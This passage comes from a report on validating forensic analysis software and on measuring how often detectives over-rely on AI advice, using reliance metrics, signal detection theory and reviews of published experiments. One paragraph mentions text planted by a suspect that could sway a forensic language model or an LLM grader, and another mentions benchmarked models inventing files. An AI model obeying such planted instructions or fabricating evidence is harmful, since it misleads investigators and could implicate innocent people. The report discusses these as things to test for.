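These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Three hundred clips recorded on one phone in one afternoon share the same hardware, system version and camera app, so if the software handles the first correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly. They provide little more evidence about other phones than a single clip would. Testers should spread the files across devices, versions and routes, and count the distinct combinations.

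### What an average hides

A test might use 1,000 files, 900 from common phones and 100 from a cheap model that the library barely covers. If the system makes 9 errors on the common phones and 40 on the cheap model, its overall accuracy is 95%, but a witness who owns the cheap phone faces a 40% chance of a wrong result. Similarly, a model that summarises chats may do well on a mostly English collection and still misread slang in the one language that matters to a case. Yin and colleagues describe a likely cause. Forensic training data often come from a few types of crime, which limits how well a model works on other cases. For example, the addresses in a dataset may come mainly from shootings.

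Systems with similar overall accuracy can also make opposite errors. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* tested programs meant to recognise AI-generated images on 48 real and 48 AI-generated western blots, which are laboratory images that show proteins as dark bands. Hive Moderation classified 53% of the images correctly and Illuminarty 56%. Hive Moderation wrongly flagged 6 real images but missed 39 of the 48 fakes, so it would let most fabricated evidence through. Illuminarty missed 14 fakes and wrongly flagged 28 of the 48 real images, which would cast suspicion on most honest people.

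A useful test report therefore gives both kinds of error for each device type, language and route, with the number of files behind each figure. Showing that the error rate is at most 1% for every phone model requires 300 error-free results per model. Few laboratories can do that much testing, so they should start with the devices common in their own cases and have the system answer "unknown" for those they have not tested. In a report with dozens of groups, a few will show high error rates by chance, so testers should run new files from those groups before drawing conclusions.

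### Benchmarks for language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. On the forensic benchmark mentioned earlier (Cherif et al., 2025), models recalled facts but failed at multi-step tasks and made up files. Those models are now old, so a laboratory should run such tasks on the model it plans to use.

Models do worse on multi-step work than on recall partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and no later step corrects an earlier mistake, it completes a ten-step analysis correctly about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. A model that checks its own work can do better. Even so, a high score on exam questions is weak evidence that a model can run an investigation by itself.

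If testers build the disk image themselves, they can easily catch invented files by having a program check every file the model names against the full list. They can also use the list to find what the model missed. Khatiwala and colleagues had to assume that their model had missed nothing, but testers who plant 50 relevant messages on a phone can count how many the model finds. Breitinger and colleagues point to a standardised method that uses synthetic ground truth in this way.

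Many benchmarks save time by using a second language model to grade the answers, but Breitinger and colleagues note that this model can be as vulnerable to planted instructions as the one being tested. A program that checks for exact facts is safer where the task allows it. Breitinger and colleagues also found no existing benchmark that measures whether text planted by a suspect can change a forensic conclusion. Laboratories can test this by running the same evidence with and without the planted text, which helps separate the errors the text causes from those the model would make anyway.

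### When a new version needs a new test

A validation result applies to the version that the testers ran. Magnet Forensics promises that the same file will produce the same result every time, but it also regularly adds new techniques. The promise can hold only if the user keeps the old version or the new techniques don't change the old results.

The amount of retesting should depend on what changed. New interface colours need little retesting. A change to the rules, the reference library, the decision threshold, the language model or its instructions can alter conclusions, so the laboratory should rerun its test files. A new type of evidence needs a new validation. For example, Ali (2026), in *Introducing PDF Analysis in Magnet Verify*, announced that the product can now examine PDF documents, but the study of 14 videos provides no evidence about PDFs. New phones and system updates call for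 new test files even if the software has not changed.

Laboratories should compare versions on a fixed set of files and add new files each time, because developers who see the same files repeatedly may tune the software to them. They should also compare the results file by file. Suppose the old and new versions each classify 285 of 300 files correctly. The new version may still have corrected ten old errors and introduced ten new ones. If the ten newly misclassified files are all originals from the same phone, the update is unsafe for cases involving that phone.

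## Measuring over-reliance

Validation estimates how often a laboratory's software is wrong. The harm from those errors depends on how often detectives follow the wrong advice. Measuring how often they do requires cases with known answers, some wrong advice, and a record of what each person would have decided without the advice.

### Answer, advice, answer again

In the usual experiment, a detective first receives the bar clip and the witness's statement and answers a question such as "Has someone edited this video?" The detective then sees the software's result and explanation and answers again. The researchers know the correct answer and have chosen the cases so that the software is sometimes wrong.

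The first answer is needed to interpret the second. If a detective ends up sharing the software's mistake, the software may have talked the detective out of a correct answer, or the detective may have been wrong from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this difference ethically important and propose two measures that capture it:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the user was first wrong and the advice was right
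- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct answers kept ÷ cases where the user was first right and the advice was wrong

A perfect user scores 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Under-reliance is how far RAIR falls below 100%, and the same gap for RSR is over-reliance. Both measures leave out cases where the user's first answer matches the advice, because a user who keeps that answer could be relying on their own judgment or on the advice.

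Judging a group of users requires both numbers. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who saw the program's advice without an explanation, RSR was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. But RAIR was only 30%, so they also kept 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. They kept their first answer about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests that reluctance to change their answers explains the high RSR better than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

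The program in that experiment was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. This gives them more errors to analyse per participant, but it may also make participants warier than they would be with a system that is wrong once in twenty cases. A laboratory that wants a realistic figure should therefore keep wrong advice rare and recruit more people.

Asking for a first answer could also change behaviour, since detectives at work usually see the software's result before forming a view. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that tested this. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw it immediately. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups, but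 over-reliance can change while accuracy stays the same.

A police version should also use detectives, because 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used lay people or online crowd workers. It should let the detectives answer "send it to an examiner", which is often the best response to a doubtful result. Researchers can count these referrals separately, since a referral prevents an error if the result is wrong but takes up an examiner's time if it is right.

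### Two teams with the same accuracy

Suppose two teams of detectives each judge the same 200 videos as edited or not edited. Without the software, both teams get the same 140 right. The software gets 160 right. It is right on 48 of the 60 videos the teams get wrong, and wrong on 28 of the 140 they get right. Neither team changes an answer that the software agrees with.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Team A finally right | Team B finally right |
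|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Team wrong, software right | 48 | 36 | 26 |
| Team right, software wrong | 28 | 14 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 162 | 162 |

Both teams finish with 81% accuracy, slightly better than the software alone. But Team A has a RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 50%, while Team B has a RAIR of 54% and an RSR of 86%. When the software is wrong, Team A abandons half of its initially correct answers, and Team B abandons one in seven.

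Like the accuracy of final decisions, the rate of agreement with the software doesn't show whether people followed the right advice. Team A agrees with the software 87% of the time and Team B 77%, but this doesn't show that Team A makes better use of it. Of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 8 reported agreement.

Researchers also define over-reliance in different ways. Some count every case where the user's final answer matches the software's wrong result, including the 12 cases where the user was wrong from the start. By that definition, Team A over-relies in 26 of 40 cases (65%) and Team B in 16 of 40 (40%), compared with 50% and 14% under Schemmer and colleagues' definition. The broader figure measures how many of the software's errors get past the detectives, while the narrower one measures how often the software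 caused the mistake. Readers can calculate either if the researchers publish the counts in the table.

A combined score can improve even when over-reliance does not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised one half of a combined score (RAIR) and lowered the other (RSR).

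### Sensitivity and threshold

A person who rejects more of the software's errors may be better at recognising them or may reject more of its advice overall. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two possibilities. Here the signal is wrong advice, and the response is rejecting it.

The theory assumes that each result makes the user suspicious to some degree, and that suspicion follows one bell curve for right results and another for wrong ones. The curves overlap, but wrong results arouse more suspicion on average. The user rejects a result when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres. Both are in standard deviations.

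d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong advice the user rejects, and F is the share of right advice the user rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 35% becomes −0.39.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (H) | 14 of 40, or 35% | 24 of 40, or 60% |
| Right advice rejected (F) | 12 of 160, or 7.5% | 22 of 160, or 13.75% |
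| z(H) | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −1.44 | −1.09 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.05 | 1.34 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.91 | 0.42 |

A sensitivity of zero would mean that a team rejects right and wrong advice equally often. A threshold above zero means that a team is reluctant to reject advice. Team B is therefore better at recognising the software's errors and needs less suspicion to reject a result.

Team B's advantage doesn't show up in its accuracy because four-fifths of the advice is right. Compared with Team A, it rejects ten more wrong results but also ten more right ones. If the bell-curve assumption holds, Team B could reach about 84% accuracy by raising its threshold to about 1.03, while Team A could reach only about 82% with its own best threshold. Team B may still have good reason to keep a low threshold, because rejecting a right result may only lead to a call to an examiner, whereas accepting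 a wrong one could make an honest witness a suspect.

A warning to "be careful with the software" may only lower detectives' threshold for rejecting its results, so that they reject more right results as well as more wrong ones. A laboratory that measures only how many errors detectives catch would mistake this for an improvement in skill.

The sensitivity figures also depend on what users knew before they saw the advice. In the 12 cases where team and software were both wrong, neither team had a reason to object, so each could have rejected at most 28 of the 40 wrong results. Comparisons are therefore fair only between groups with the same cases and similar first answers. Small samples are also a problem, because if a detective rejects none of four wrong results, H is zero and the formula gives minus infinity. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small correction to the counts or by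 fitting one model to everyone's answers.

### Equal accuracy with a lower standard of evidence

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used signal detection theory to test whether a system that recommends an answer changes how much evidence people require. In a task inspired by forensic identification, they compared it with a hypothesis-driven system, which helps the user explore the evidence and its uncertainties but gives no recommendation.

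The 290 participants, recruited online, judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some words were deliberately misleading. One group worked alone. Three groups received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time. One of these received only the recommendation, another also received an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group used the hypothesis-driven system. The signal was the theme, so participants with a low threshold readily accepted that a theme was present.

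Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that received recommendations had lower thresholds than people working alone. The difference was 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.34 with the explanation and 0.21 with the tools. The hypothesis-driven group's threshold was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

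If the "theme" were a match between a suspect and a piece of evidence, a lower threshold would mean more false matches and fewer missed ones. A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse, although Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. Without advice, people had a high threshold of 1.16, so they tended to miss themes that were there, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral.

The evidence that hypothesis-driven advice does not shift the threshold is also inconclusive. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the true shift could be as large as 0.2, about the same as with a plain recommendation. All the participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the experiment does not show how forensic examiners would behave.

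### Too much advice, or the wrong advice

Guo and colleagues point out a contradiction in how people usually talk about over-reliance. Suppose a team does better than its members alone but worse than the software alone. The team seems to under-rely on the software, because it would have scored higher by always following it. Yet most of the team's mistakes may come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

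One approach separates how much advice people accept from which advice they accept. In this approach, the reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the user follows the software. Teams A and B each have 76 disagreements with the software. Team A follows it in 50 of them (66%) and Team B in 30 (39%).

They then compare each team with an ideal user who has the same information and always makes the best use of it. In the most generous version, this user resolves all 76 disagreements correctly, follows the software in 48 of them (63%), and gets 188 cases right. The minimum standard is the higher of the software's score alone and the users' score alone, here the software's 160. Combining people and software could therefore add at most 28 correct answers.

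Both teams get 162 right, 26 short of the ideal. To find out why, Guo and colleagues define a second ideal user, who must accept advice as often as the team did but chooses the best cases in which to accept it. The software was right in only 48 disagreements, but Team A accepted its advice in 50, so even this user would make two mistakes.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 188 | 188 |
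| Ideal user who accepts advice as often as the team | 186 | 170 |
| Actual result | 162 | 162 |
| Lost by accepting too much or too little advice | 2 | 18 |
| Lost by accepting advice in the wrong cases | 24 | 8 |

Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the 28 possible gains. They call the first kind reliance loss, which is 7% for Team A and 64% for Team B. The second kind, discrimination loss, is 86% for Team A and 29% for Team B. Team A accepts about the right amount of advice but often in the wrong cases, so urging it to trust the software less would not help much. Team B loses points mostly by rejecting good advice.

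The result depends heavily on what the ideal user can know. The ideal user scores 188 only if the available information reveals every error, which is rarely true for a detective who can't read file structures. If the user had only the two conflicting answers, the best policy would be to follow the software every time, because it is right in 48 of the 76 disagreements. That policy scores 160, and both teams already do better. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases and finding the best response for each group.

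They used the method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because of over-reliance. Participants did accept advice somewhat more often than the ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

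In another reanalysed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the software was so much better than the participants that always following it scored nearly as well as the ideal, so the experiment could show little about how people and software complement each other. Detectives judging file structures may also be much less accurate than the software. If they do no better than guessing alone, overruling the software by instinct will not help, and the more useful measure is whether they refer doubtful results to an examiner.

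The calculations above treat all mistakes as equally bad, but the method also works with different weights for different mistakes. A police force could count wrongly suspecting a witness as five times as bad as missing an edit, as long as it chooses the weights before it sees the results.

### Measuring reliance in live casework

Supervisors need indirect measures of over-reliance in real cases, because the truth is often unknown and detectives rarely record an opinion before they see the software's result. Data protection regulators have suggested several such measures to check that human oversight of automated decisions is more than a formality.

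The simplest measure is the override rate, which is how often people reject the software's result. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, advises organisations to log every override and the reason for it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that also covers law enforcement, treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the final guidelines followed in July 2025.

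An override rate is hard to interpret without the software's error rate. If validation shows that the software is wrong in 20% of similar cases and detectives override 2% of its results, they catch at most one error in ten. At higher override rates, this upper limit is a less useful guide to how many errors they actually catch. Team A overrides 13% of results, which would catch 65% of the errors if every override corrected one, but it catches only 35%.

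People may also keep quiet about errors they notice. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites a study of software that profiled job seekers in Poland. An adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct the software's profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. A low override rate in such an office may reflect fear more than trust in the software. The authority warns that being monitored can itself discourage staff from questioning the algorithm.

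Software can also log how long a detective spends on a result and which evidence they open. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded both in an experiment with 308 people who answered difficult questions with help from a language model. They also measured how often participants followed correct and incorrect answers, and so did not have to assume that clicking on a source meant checking it properly.

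Such logs are best for detecting when no checking took place. A detective who accepts a 50-page chat summary after four seconds cannot have compared it with the messages. But spending more time doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the hypothesis-driven group took 48.5 seconds per decision and the group with a plain recommendation took 28.9, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Logs can also miss good checks, because a detective may phone the witness to ask about a software update and never open the decision path.

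Blind re-examination gives stronger evidence. An examiner forms an opinion from the original file without seeing the software's result or the detective's decision. The sample must include results that the detective accepted, because that is where over-reliance occurs. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, recommends sampling a share of decision logs, such as 10%, with a mix of outcomes.

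Suppose detectives accepted 900 of the software's results last year and rejected 100. Examiners recheck 90 of the accepted results and find 9 wrong, then recheck all 100 rejected results and find 30 wrong. At that rate, about 90 of the 900 accepted results were wrong, so detectives accepted roughly 75% of the software's 120 or so errors. Because the estimate of 90 errors comes from a small sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. Rechecking only the accepted results would have shown that about 10% were wrong, but not how many errors detectives had caught.

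An examiner who uses the same outdated reference library as the software may repeat its mistake. A second detective who sees the same software result is an even weaker check, because both detectives may trust it for the same reason. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with serious effects, and that organisations record how often reviewers disagree. A police force could make that disagreement more informative by hiding the software's result from one reviewer.

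The EDPS and the Dutch Data Protection Authority also suggest giving people some decisions to make without the system. Those decisions show how well people do alone and whether their skills are declining, but not how they respond to wrong advice.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong result that a tester deliberately puts into a detective's workload. Because the tester knows the result is wrong, seeded errors measure over-reliance directly, even when the truth about ordinary cases is unknown. The ICO and the Dutch Data Protection Authority call this technique mystery shopping. Seeded errors can also be used for training, but that use has different requirements.

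The best test uses realistic errors, because a result that attributes an iPhone video to a Samsung camera would be too easy to catch. The tester could film a video on a phone with the latest update, have the software compare it with a library that has no originals from that version, and use the false "not camera original" result. The tester could also use errors that the software made during validation. The set should also include edited videos for which the software reported "no signs of manipulation", or the test will miss detectives who never question that result.

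The workload also needs plenty of correct results. Otherwise, a detective who rejects everything would get a perfect score, and the laboratory couldn't calculate sensitivity. Testers should also log whether the detective opened the item that would have exposed the error, to distinguish detectives who never looked at it from those who looked but didn't understand it.

Planting false results in live cases is risky because a detective might act on one before anyone withdraws it. The EDPS advises injecting anomalies only when this does not affect individuals or harm operators' performance. It also advises recording the accuracy and speed of each response. For police work, invented cases or copies of closed ones are safer. Detectives may be more careful if they know that a case is a test, so the measured rate of over-reliance may be lower than the rate in ordinary work.

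Small tests give very uncertain results. If detectives accept 15 of 30 seeded errors, the estimated acceptance rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side takes nearly 100 seeded errors.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between designs. Suppose detectives using a new explanation format accept 9 of 30 seeded errors, and detectives using the old one accept 15 of 30. The new format looks 20 percentage points better, but the data are consistent with anything from 4 points worse to 44 points better. A laboratory that adopted the new format on this evidence could easily be responding to chance.

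If ten detectives each receive three seeded errors, one person's habits affect three of the responses, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals indicate. Three errors are also far too few to judge an individual. If every detective had a 50% chance of accepting each error, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one of the ten would accept all three, and a supervisor might then retrain that person because of a chance result.

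### Why trust questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking detectives how much they trust the software is easier than running any of these tests, but their answers predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

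Even if we could perfectly predict how often people follow advice, we would not know whether they follow it when it is wrong. A detective who rates their trust in the software six out of seven may be right to trust it that much and still catch most of its errors, while another who gives the same rating may catch none.

Questionnaires can also miss changes in behaviour. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to the advice on hotel reviews, participants switched to correct advice more often, and RAIR rose from 30% to 39%. Their average trust rating barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

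Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why detectives behave as they do. If the logs show that detectives in a unit never open the linked evidence, they may explain that the viewer takes two minutes to load or that their supervisor treats every referral to an examiner as a delay.

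## What experiments show about explanations and reliance

To find out whether an explanation changes reliance, researchers give two groups of people the same advice, some of it wrong, and show the explanation to only one group. If that group accepts more of the wrong advice, the explanation has increased over-reliance. Very few of these experiments have police officers as participants.

### Police officers and explained advice

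In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and had to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations. The officer then chose a location.

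The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location they would favour. For the cash machine, they favoured the location near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either the favoured location or the other one, and gave a short reason in about half the cases. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

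| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matching it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice about 0.38 points more when it matched their own judgment. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 0.13 to an increase of 0.40. Each extra point of trust in a recommendation was associated with about 28% higher odds that the officer followed it.

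Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI, but the experiment could not measure over-reliance because neither location was the right answer. They also tested whether explanations affected officers' trust, but not whether they affected officers' choices. Their analysis left out a group that received no recommendation, whose choices could have shown how often officers pick the favoured location without advice. Some officers who "followed" matching advice may have done what they had already planned.

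The experiment shows that officers trust advice more when it fits what they already believe. So a detective who suspects the witness in the bar case is probably the least likely to question a false "not camera original" result.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 lay people decided where to send patrols. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigators' notes, chose a location, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. The AI was wrong in four rounds. Some participants saw only its choice, while others also received an explanation as text, as a graphic or as both.

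No format made the lay participants better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and there were no major differences among the officers either. Officers chose correctly in about four of eight rounds and lay people in about three. Lay people still rated the graphic and the combined format as more useful than no explanation. Officers with the combined format reported more trust than the other officers (61 against 41 on a scale from −100 to 100), but the 12 officers were divided among four formats, so there were only about three in each group.

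This is weak evidence that explanations cannot help. Nobody can know where a patrol would have done the most good, so the researchers had to assign the right answers themselves, which limited how much participants could gain from careful reasoning. The comments are more informative. Twelve lay participants wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

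### Fingerprints and faces

Fingerprint examiners have worked with machine suggestions for decades. When a laboratory searches a database for matches to a crime-scene print, the software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. The list contains no explanation, but the examiner can see which candidate the software ranks as most likely.

In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the order of prints in a candidate list affects examiners' conclusions. They put 3,680 lists (55,200 comparisons) into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was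 further down.

The order in which the software listed the prints influenced examiners' conclusions, even though they had the prints in front of them and were trained to compare them. Examiners have some reason to look most closely at the top of the list, since the software usually puts a true match there.

A similar effect appears in face matching by people without that training. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some pairs carried a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged them the same or different. The labels moved ratings by a full step on the response scale, whether they named a computer or a person.

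The volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well with the labels as without them. Only their threshold for calling a pair a match changed, as in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. This suggests that the volunteers were still studying the faces, so telling them to look more carefully might not have helped.

### From mixed results to the cost of checking

Researchers had hoped that explanations would expose a system's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this in an experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Online participants classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether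 it was right or wrong.

Other experiments gave different answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 user studies and found many contradictions. Some studies found automation bias, while others found little or none. Explanations that raised users' confidence in one system caused doubt in another. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the conflict comes from differences between tasks and users that the papers describe poorly. For example, a doctor who can choose a treatment from the raw data needs an explanation less than a beginner does.

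Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed a more specific reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. An explanation that marks the route lets people check the answer by following a line, which is much easier than solving a hard maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. The size of the reward for correct answers also affected over-reliance.

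This could explain why explanations failed in the earlier experiments. Highlighting a few words in a review doesn't save much work, because the reader still has to read the whole review to check whether those words are misleading. A detective has the same problem with an explanation like "`moov` comes before `mdat`", which only an examiner can assess.

### Explanations and sources from a language model

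Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A language model supplied an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both.

| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
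|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with unexplained wrong answers more often than with unexplained right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of that benefit.

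Whether the explanation is worth including depends on how often the system is right. Suppose it answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and people agree with it at the rates in the table. Adding an explanation to the sources then leads them to accept about 59 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. In this case, the explanation does more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

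That could easily be true in the bar case, where accepting a wrong result may turn the police against an honest witness. The real number of accepted errors could also be higher than 9 in 1,000, because people may check less when a system is rarely wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. Participants clicked on at least one link in about a quarter of the tasks that included links. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Most of them still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

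Some of the model's explanations contradicted its own answers. For instance, it answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at roughly half. Spotting these contradictions took no specialist knowledge, but participants still agreed with the wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations had this flaw, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

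### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 online participants judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict appeared in the same window as two evidence documents, which participants could open with a click. They could use the AI's verdict or do more research.

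One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Participants read far more of the evidence than those in Kim and colleagues' study. Overall, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one.

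Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helps people assess AI output critically, so that explanations need not cause over-reliance. But every participant had the evidence, so the experiment did not test what happens without it. The available answers may also have mattered, because participants who doubted a verdict could ask for more research without penalty, while those in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to commit to an answer.

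The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment as a chapter, so the thesis and the paper count as one piece of evidence. The correlation of 0.425 between trust and following advice, given earlier, also comes from this experiment. It warrants caution because the paper also reports negative correlations within each of the three groups, which are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall.

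### Warning people about bias

An explanation can also describe a system's weaknesses. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart that showed whether an AI system was biased against an ethnic group. Forty-eight online participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from real criminal records. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI's recommendation, and 32 with both the recommendation and the chart.

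Participants agreed with the recommendation 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The recommendations could not have improved accuracy, because the researchers had made them right exactly half the time. The agreement rates combine agreement with right and wrong recommendations, so they do not measure over-reliance.

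Daish and colleagues report that decisions became fairer. They calculated the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 points when people worked alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart.

Much or all of this improvement may come from differences in the number of decisions. With only four decisions per ethnic group, one mistake changes a group's accuracy by 25 percentage points. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average accuracy gap between the groups of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16, and 14 over 32. The reported gaps follow almost the same pattern. The researchers ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but a fair comparison would need the same number of decisions in each condition.

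### Time pressure and experience

The best recent evidence on time pressure comes from a medical study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds.

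The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some participants abandoned correct estimates, which the researchers defined as those on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, a participant who had been correct alone moved to the wrong side along with the AI. In 29 cases, the AI corrected a participant's mistake.

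Of the 38 harmful changes, 19 occurred under the time limit and 19 without it. In those cases, the estimates were 27.8 points from the truth under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, but with so few cases this difference could be due to chance. There is better evidence that people relied more on the AI when hurried. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it completely.

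More experienced participants, by contrast, relied less on the AI. After allowing for confidence, those with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower on this scale than those with less than five. Participants who were more confident when working alone also relied less on the AI.

The 7% figure counts all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. It is therefore not a rate of over-reliance as Schemmer and colleagues define it, and the rate among cases where someone could have been misled must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and estimates made weeks apart vary anyway, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without any advice. Rosbach and colleagues also showed the AI's reasoning alongside every estimate, so the study provides no evidence about whether explanations helped.

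### Military cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

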